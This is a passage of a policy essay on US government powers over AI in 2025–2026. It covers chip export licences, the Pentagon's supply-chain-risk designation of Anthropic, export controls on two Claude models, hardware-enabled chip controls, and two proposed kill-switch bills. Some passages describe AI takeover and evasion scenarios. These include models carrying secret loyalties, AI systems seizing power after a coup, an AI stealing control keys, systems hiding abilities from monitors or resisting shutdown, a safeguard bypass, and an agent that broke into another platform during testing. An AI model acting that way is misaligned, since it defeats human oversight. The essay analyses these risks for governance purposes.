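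The payments have been small so far, mainly because of the Chinese government. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Beijing was issuing its own import licences. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

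By December the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for sale to Chinese companies. If all of them sold at an assumed price of $30,000 each, a 25% share would come to about $4.4 billion, but Nvidia had sold very few. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company stopped shipping the chips to China in mid-November, and that its acting chief executive did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

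In the same week, BIS tightened its rules on remote access to chips. Officials who cared only about revenue would probably not have done that, so the licences still serve their original purpose as well as raising money. But a later president will inherit a tested way to charge for licences.

### The AI Safety Institute under a new name

In November 2023 Biden's officials created the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. They wanted it to work out how to test advanced models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons. It could not compel companies, but in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before and after release.

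The institute had no statute of its own. In October 2024 more than sixty companies, universities and other organisations asked Congress to pass one before the end of the year, but it didn't. Trump's officials could therefore change the institute's work by administrative decision.

The institute's director left in February 2025. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and added a goal of reducing "ideological bias". Some researchers who received it objected anonymously. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been used to justify censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models for serious dangers. It would also look for security flaws and foreign influence in other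 countries' models, and oppose foreign regulation that burdened American companies.

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found DeepSeek's models less capable, much easier to trick into harmful answers, and more likely to repeat the Chinese government's narratives. Lutnick cited the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may well be right, but the department that published them also promotes American exports. Much of CAISI's original technical work also continued. In the same month OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two serious flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using.

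This fits the definition of successor capture, but many people would call it an ordinary change of policy after an election. The institute had very little power that a successor could abuse, because companies could stop cooperating whenever they liked. For the same reason, it could do little to protect the public under either president.

### A label meant for saboteurs

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon still cleared the company for top secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

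That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance but gave up most of the others. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data when they wrote the existing laws. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

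Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March, under two laws that Congress had passed to protect government computer systems from spies and saboteurs.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
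| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest act covered | to "otherwise subvert" a system | to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the company get a hearing first? | The statute doesn't require one | Yes, unless the need to act is urgent |
| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Judge set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Court upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026 |

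The judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, provisionally blocked the designation under the 2010 law in late March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes the government's evidence as slim. It consisted of a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, who feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, so its only remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press.

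Lin also found that officials had not behaved as if they believed Anthropic was a saboteur. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he labelled it a danger. Michael emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Agencies were soon discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI suppliers, but concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its views, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing.

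### Why the appeals court disagreed

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the 2018 law and ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Lin had treated one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as an ordinary problem that the company promptly fixed. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

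The majority gave "manipulate" its plain meaning of skilfully arranging or controlling something. A company could therefore be a risk without meaning any harm, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of access to installed models did not settle the matter, because the company shapes every new version through training and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever.

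Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court's majority thought the lack of an earlier hearing had made no difference. The Pentagon sent its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused in June to change his mind.

On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. Officials turned against it only after it rejected the contract term. The law professor Eugene Volokh reproduces this passage of the ruling in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin had read the same officials' statements as evidence that they wanted to punish a critic, but the majority read them as strong language about a business dispute. It left the president and the defence secretary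 to weigh the risks, according to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress had meant hostile, deceptive acts, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced the terms of a contract. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She did not rule on the free speech claim because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

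The trade association CCIA makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It thinks the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, as had employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and a group of retired military officers. The government had one outside supporter in the case, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the Pentagon can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

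Thayer's concern is reasonable, since no commander wants to discover during an operation that a supplier objects to it. But the Pentagon could have addressed this by buying from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The designation went further, because it also affected the Pentagon's other suppliers.

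Litigation did narrow the ban. Hegseth had originally prohibited military contractors, in a social media post, from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work. Under the designation she was reviewing, they could even use it as a tool for writing military software.

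On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, when Clearinghouse last updated *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

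The two results suggest that a few words in a statute can matter a great deal. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition. Who the judges were may also have mattered, since Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed both judges in the majority. But George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson.

The 2010 law dates from Barack Obama's presidency, so using it against Anthropic was successor capture. Using the 2018 law was repurposing, because Trump had signed it. So far, the courts have restrained the use of the 2010 law but not the 2018 law.

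### Two models go dark

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Rozenshtein explains that the company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

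The Commerce Department issued the order in an "is informed" letter, a type of letter it does not normally publish. It had previously used these letters mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented, because the models had not been under export restrictions before and the order covered every foreigner in the world.

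David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's account. He said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it had refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow technique that revealed a few minor software flaws. According to Anthropic, the government already knew about the flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

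Outsiders could not tell who was right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which added to suspicions that officials were continuing the quarrel over the Pentagon contract. But a serious flaw in one company's safeguards would also be a good reason to act against that company alone.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use. The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that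 are essential to national security.

### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions apply only if something is exported. An American company that sends a model's weights abroad has probably exported technology. But someone using Fable over the internet sends questions to Anthropic's computers and gets answers back, without ever receiving the weights.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The rule could cover Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights. It fits ordinary users less well, because BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

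The government could answer that rivals can copy much of what makes a model valuable by using its outputs. In "distillation", a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation with reverse engineering, in which a programmer slowly reconstructs source code from a finished program. The regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed export rule even though they can be reverse engineered, so distillation seems a poor reason to apply the rule to chats with a model.

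Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained the information needed to develop hacking tools covered by the regulations. This could justify controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

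Trump's officials had also given up a clearer legal basis for part of what they wanted when they rescinded Biden's worldwide licensing plan in May 2025, saying that it stifled innovation. The plan would have put the weights of advanced models on the export control list. Sanctions law would have been a risky alternative. The government has used it to restrict some cloud services for Russia, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

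A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not an export. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, without settling whether it had the power to impose them.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days before the letter, stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The letter did not strictly contradict this, because officials took their licensing power from the export statute. Even a clause barring them from using other laws to require licences might have achieved little, because executive orders normally give outsiders no right to enforce them in court.

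Later in June, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the company did so even though they cited no law. OpenAI may have agreed that caution was sensible, since the model had strong hacking abilities. But the government had also just forced a competitor to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had strong reason to avoid a similar letter.

The unpublished review framework of August could have made such requests more predictable, at least for participating companies, which may know what it says. The public can read the clause disclaiming licensing but not the procedure that determines how voluntary the reviews are in practice.

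### Who limited these powers

Officials did improvise powers over AI, but the cases only partly support building formal powers instead. Congress had never created a power to approve models, and Trump's officials had abolished the control on weights, yet the government still made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. For this kind of harm, *c*, the share that a ruler could do without a purpose-built control, looks high, so declining to build a licensing office would have protected the company very little.

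However, the improvised power was clumsy, so using it had harmful side effects. Export law distinguishes foreigners from Americans, but an AI company can't easily tell which of its customers are foreign, so the order also cut off American users. Rozenshtein thought that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. A purpose-built power might have let officials keep one disfavoured model off the market for months while everyone else carried on as usual. We can't tell from these cases whether officials would have stopped improvising if they had had such a power.

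The courts helped in only one of the four cases. Lin blocked the designation under the 2010 law within about a month, and the government's lawyers gave up part of the ban while defending it. But the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon, and the export controls ended before the courts could settle whether they were legal. In 2018, Congress had made such controls hard to challenge by exempting decisions under the export law from the usual procedures for judicial review. In the chip case, the companies that could most easily have sued had agreed to pay.

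Members of Congress complained, held hearings and published Huang's testimony, but didn't stop any of these actions. The 2010 law requires the defence secretary to explain a designation to congressional committees but not to get their approval, so the requirement is a weak limit. Hegseth sent the letters without describing any less intrusive measures he had considered, and the designation stayed in place until Lin acted.

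Commercial pressure helped some companies resist the government and pushed others to cooperate. Officials who called Anthropic a security risk still wanted Mythos, so they kept talking to the company. Anthropic also had the money for two lawsuits and a strong reason to fight, because it saw its two restrictions as part of its founding purpose. Nvidia wanted licences and OpenAI wanted to release a model, and both found it easier to cooperate. A smaller developer in Anthropic's position might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms.

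The most effective limit on the chip payments came from China's government, which was pursuing its own industrial policy and did not care whether the American president followed the constitution. If China decides that it wants the chips, that limit will disappear, and a later president will be able to collect the money.

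## Designing AI controls for an unknown successor

China's industrial policy and American officials' wish to use Mythos restrained the government in 2025 and 2026, but nobody planned either as a limit. A government that wants reliable limits has to design them. Colonial history is only a partial guide to that work, because AI controls differ from colonial institutions in ways that sometimes help a bad successor and sometimes hinder one.

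### Fewer people who could refuse

In April 1930 two platoons of the Royal Garhwal Rifles, Indian soldiers in British service, refused to act against unarmed protesters in Peshawar, and the British lost control of the city for more than a week. AI controls give far fewer people the chance to refuse. In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models were taken offline by a letter that only some officials had to write and one company had to obey. A government that could restrict chips remotely might be able to act without the company's cooperation.

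AI could also replace the officials. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, notes that even dictators rely on other people to fight, administer and work. AI systems that could do these jobs better than human experts would remove that restraint. A president could staff the ministries and the army with systems trained to obey him alone. The head of an AI company could have its research systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to design weapons or hack into military robots.

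Even Weber's obedient officials could resign, leak documents or work slowly, but automated officials might do none of these things. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army in a hurry buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first if they conflict.

Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to check them for secret loyalties, and to share their strongest systems with several independent bodies. It also wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but it expects that there are some no one person could remove. It also thinks leaders may never contemplate a coup if no clear opportunity arises.

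A model trained to refuse some orders would restore a little of the check that is lost when automation replaces people who could refuse them. But the D.C. Circuit's majority counted Anthropic's trained restrictions as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the company, so a supplier that followed Forethought's advice might lose its military contracts. Training a model to refuse only unlawful orders would be easier to defend, since the Pentagon had asked for "all lawful uses", but someone would still have to decide, perhaps within seconds, whether an order was lawful.

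### Moving elsewhere

When Ghana's cocoa board paid too little, farmers near the borders smuggled their crop into Côte d'Ivoire and Togo. Most AI customers can switch suppliers much more easily. A business that lost access to Anthropic's new models in June could use another company's models the same day. Developers can also move abroad, although relocating data centres and staff is slow and expensive.

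Release approval is less useful both to a successor who wants to silence someone and against dangerous models, because people can get what it blocks elsewhere. Buyers of the most advanced chips have far fewer alternatives, so chip controls are more effective whoever holds them, and they need stronger limits for that reason.

### A successor that isn't human

The next controller might be an AI system. Forethought describes a coup whose leader relies on AI systems that only appear to share the leader's goals. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves. Control could also pass to AI systems without an election or a coup. This would happen if a licensing office let AI systems review every application and its human heads got used to approving whatever the systems recommended.

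Some of the limits that work on people would be much weaker if the successor were an AI system. Ministers obey courts partly because they fear prison or losing office, and nobody knows what would have a similar effect on an AI system. One with strong hacking abilities might also steal the digital keys to a control that no politician could capture. This is a reason to keep such keys on equipment with no network connection and to require a person to use them. It is also a reason to prefer powers that can only stop things over powers that can choose who may continue. If an AI system took over a switch that could only shut down all the world's large data centres at once, it would probably be running in one of them and would shut itself down by using the switch.

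### Chips that enforce rules under shared control

The most ambitious technical proposal is the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, introduced it in a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research agency. A flexHEG would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip into a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor. If someone breaks the seal, the device erases the secret keys it needs to work.
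2. The second processor watches the instructions and data going in and out of the chip. In one version, all the data has to pass through it, so it can block work as well as observe it.
3. It compares the work with a set of rules, such as a maximum number of operations for one training run.
4. If the work complies, the processor lets it continue and can sign a statement to that effect. If not, it stops the work.
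5. To change the rules, the parties that share control have to approve the new version with their digital signatures.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call the second processor a "guarantee processor". They consider several ways to build the system, from software changes to hardware that manufacturers could add to existing chips or build into new ones. Software changes would be the quickest but also the easiest for a chip's owner to defeat. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual and lists other rules they might enforce, including limits on dataset size and checks on a model's design.

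The fifth step determines what a successor would inherit. If one government could sign new rules alone, whoever took over that government could decide what every such chip in the world was allowed to compute. A successor would need other governments' consent to new rules if several governments had to sign them.

The flexibility is valuable because AI changes quickly, but by Mahoney and Thelen's test it also makes conversion easier. Simpler mechanisms give a successor fewer ways to repurpose them. Under a "fixed set" rule, for example, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a group of chips chosen in advance, which stops its owner from adding it to a huge cluster. A later ruler could not turn such a limit into a ban on particular research. But the limit would gradually become less effective as developers learned to do more with small clusters, and nobody could tighten it on chips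 already sold.

"Offline licensing" falls between the two. Each chip gets a signed licence for a certain amount of computing and stops when that runs out, so it needs no permanent connection to the authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends working on offline licences and fixed sets alongside flexHEGs, partly to reduce risks sooner. But licensing leaves the issuer a lot of discretion, and a successor could punish a company by not renewing its licences.

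### Proving compliance without opening the files

The private inspections that Sastry and colleagues hoped for might work as follows. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. Each chip counts the operations it performs for a run and signs the total. The developer adds up these totals and produces a "zero-knowledge proof" that the run stayed below the limit, which lets the inspector verify the claim without seeing the facts behind it. The inspector doesn't learn the run's exact size, what data the developer used or what the model can do.

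Proving a more complicated statement, such as that a model passed a certain safety test, can take far more computing than running the test itself. A flexHEG could avoid most of that extra computing, because its guarantee processor would do the check privately and sign the result. But everyone would have to trust the processor and its maker.

This kind of verification protects people less if a successor can choose the questions. Each yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 20 of them can identify one item among more than a million. An official who could ask whether a company's training data included a certain newspaper, and then whether its customers included a certain political party, would soon learn a great deal. So the parties would need to agree on a short list of permitted questions, and adding one should be as hard as changing the rules on the chips.

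The proofs also cover only chips that report. To rule out secret use of other chips, inspectors need to know how many chips exist and roughly where they are. Private verification can therefore replace a register of what people compute, but inspectors would still need one of who owns the chips.

### A switch that can only stop everything

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a different way to protect people from whoever controls the chips. His essay *d/acc: one year later* suggested putting a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Buterin would turn to this only if legal liability for harm done by AI proved too weak. He wanted humanity to be able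 to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

The signatures would not refer to any particular device, and anyone who received a week's signatures could pass them on. The three bodies therefore could not keep one company's machines running without doing the same for everyone else's, and nobody could use the switch to punish a newspaper, an opposition party or a disfavoured developer. In the formula that compared the three views, Buterin's design therefore reduces *H*, the harm that a hostile successor could do.

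Still, someone could abuse the switch. One of the bodies could threaten to withhold its signature until it got something it wanted. A government that had secretly stockpiled chips without the trusted component could gain a huge advantage by halting everyone else's. The switch might also be too destructive to use. If hospitals, banks and power grids come to depend on AI, the three bodies could hesitate to stop all of it even in a real emergency. Stopping one dangerous model would do much less damage, so Buterin's switch suits a danger from AI development as a whole better than one from a single reckless company.

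### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit, and that it would destroy trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper Chip as a warning. He rejected the comparison with features for finding or wiping a phone remotely, because phone owners choose to turn those on. Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this argument, since Chinese regulators had summoned it a few days earlier over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

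Supporters of chip tracking reply that a chip can report its location without having an off switch. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that could help data centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Designers can also publish how a mechanism works so that buyers can look for flaws, and divide control of it so that nobody can take it over by stealing one key.

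Nvidia's chips already accept only firmware (a device's basic software) signed by Nvidia. A government that can give Nvidia orders may therefore already have some power over chips in other people's data centres. If so, the chips would be subject to outside control even without a shared mechanism, because Nvidia alone would hold the key that signs their firmware.

Reber's argument is strongest against a remote off switch that one party controls, and much weaker against a fixed limit or a location report. Shared control doesn't fully answer the argument, because attackers who found a flaw in the enclosure or the guarantee processor could bypass every key-holder at once, and the manufacturer might not be able to repair millions of chips.

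### How many keys?

Suppose three bodies each hold a key, and a restriction on chips takes effect only when enough of them sign. Each body has a 20% chance, independent of the others, of being under hostile control at a critical moment.

If each of three keyholders has an independent 20% chance of being captured and all three must sign, the chance of misuse is 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%. But any one captured holder can then block a badly needed restriction, and the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or 48.8%. If two signatures are enough, misuse and blocking each require at least two captured holders, so the chance of each is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%.

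Requiring all three signatures therefore lowers the chance of misuse by 9.6 percentage points and raises the chance of blocking by 38.4 points, four times as much. The three-signature rule is better only if misuse would be more than four times as harmful as failing to act. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship above all might accept that trade, but someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone would not.

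These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent. The same political movement might win power in several countries, one government might pressure all three holders, or they might all store their keys on equipment with the same flaw. In the table, each holder still has a 20% chance of capture, but the captures are correlated. A correlation of 0.5 means that half the time one outcome applies to all three holders, and the other half their outcomes are independent.

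| Correlation | All three must sign: misuse | All three must sign: blocking | Two of three must sign: misuse or blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 48.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 41.6% | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | 10.4% | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When all three holders must sign, even a correlation of 0.05 would more than double the chance of misuse, to about 1.8%. At a correlation of 1, three keys protect no better than one. Roughly this happened when KADU's politicians joined Kenyatta's party, and a rule that had needed the consent of two parties then needed only one. Choosing holders who are unlikely to be taken over together may therefore matter more than adding a fourth or fifth. A court, a foreign government and a scientific body would probably be better than three agencies led by one president's appointees.

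Buterin's chips reverse the two risks because they need signatures from all three holders to keep running. Any one captured holder could halt the world's large AI data centres, and the chance that at least one is captured is 48.8% if captures are independent. All three would have to be captured to keep the machines running when an honest holder would have stopped them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

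How limits on government power fared after independence suggests that any new power over AI should have a narrow purpose, a published standard, an expiry date, prompt court review, an outside enforcer, and a requirement to delete records that a successor could misuse. Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July 2026 that would give the American government formal powers to stop frontier models, but neither comes close to including all six safeguards.

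The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026. It covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, and could consider any factor that seemed relevant. A successor could use these updates to bring in much smaller companies.

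The secretary could issue an order after deciding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- a system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
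- a system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second has a threshold for harm. Current models quite often do things that nobody intended, so a hostile secretary could probably find an incident at almost any large company. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the power as covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower because it requires an incident to have already happened, but broader because the incident need not have been catastrophic.

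Companies would also need to be able to suspend individual users whom the secretary identified as likely to break the law or the product's terms of service. After an incident, the secretary could order companies to suspend these users, as long as the order was "proportionate". A successor who wanted to cut off particular people could find this power more useful than the power to shut down a whole system. Buterin designed his switch to make this kind of targeting impossible.

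A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The bill also sets no expiry date for the orders or for itself. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but not to the public.

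The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the data a system collects about how it runs and how people use it. Investigators need such evidence after an accident. But the bill sets no date for deleting it, so a successor could search it years later for other purposes. Congress could require companies to delete records of individual users when an investigation ends, unless a judge approved keeping them longer.

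The bill might not cover the incident that preceded it. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved. The sponsors could reply that the bill defines one kind of testing as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an agent has left that environment once it attacks another company.

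### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combines the private audits described earlier with an emergency power for the secretary of commerce to restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The model must pose a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must also come from the model's help with a weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime it commits without real human oversight, or from its escape from control.

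Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. A successor therefore could not extend the law to small developers, but might raise the thresholds to exempt a friendly company.

The emergency power works in two stages. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without warning if the danger leaves no time. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the secretary can't repeat it unless the facts have materially changed. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which must produce a decision within 30 days. The secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order, but also chooses who runs the hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new written finding.

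The bill stops courts from reviewing a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, except for claims that the law itself or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether a company could argue, as Anthropic did before Judge Lin, that officials were using a valid law to punish its views. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse without making it final, the company might never get an ordinary hearing in court. The bill would allow a provisional order to last more than twice as long as the export controls on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days. Congress could close most of this gap by letting a judge review provisional orders within a week while they stayed in force.

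Once an order is final, the protection is much better. A federal court in Washington would have to set a timetable within 10 days of a lawsuit, and could cancel the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with some redactions, and tell congressional committees about every order within three days.

The bill's most useful protection against improvised powers is a clause that makes this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official tried to use another law. LawAI, a legal research group, had said that using old powers on frontier AI without due process was a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible. The clause would probably have covered the June export controls, since officials defended them by citing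 the danger of cyberweapons. But it applies only when officials cite an imminent catastrophic risk, so a president who called a company an unreliable supplier could still use the law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

Companies and auditors would have to keep full assessment reports for at least five years, and the bill does not require them to delete anything afterwards. Each large private developer would also have to tell the government who owns 5% or more of the company, or did in the previous five years. These disclosures could expose hidden foreign control, but they would also give a successor a list of investors to put pressure on.

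A successor could also misuse the law by refusing to enforce it. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general, whom the president doesn't appoint, sue developers. But if the US attorney general sued the same company over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. A US attorney general friendly to the company could file a weak suit and settle it cheaply.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
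|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Weak: most incidents need no minimum harm | Fairly strong: large-scale harm from listed causes |
| Published standard | Incidents defined in the bill, but orders can stay secret | Risks defined in the bill, and final orders published |
| Expiry date | None for orders or the law | 45 days for provisional orders, 90 for final ones (renewable), none for the law |
| Prompt court review | Appeals court, with no deadline | Fast for final orders, mostly barred for provisional ones |
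| Outside enforcer | Appeals court | District court, with quick notice to Congress |
| Deletion of records | None | None |

According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a June draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have ended two of its main sections after three years, but the July bill has no expiry date. Expiry dates sometimes work. Congress renewed the Patriot Act's power to collect business records several times before letting it lapse in March 2020. But an expiry date also lets a minority in Congress end a useful protection by blocking its renewal. Short time limits on individual orders carry less of that risk, since a later secretary can issue a new order if the danger returns.

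The two bills would conflict if both passed as they stand. The FRONTIER Act would block other laws from authorising the same kind of restriction unless they mention its emergency section, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. Developers could argue that homeland security officials had no power to act against an imminent catastrophe.

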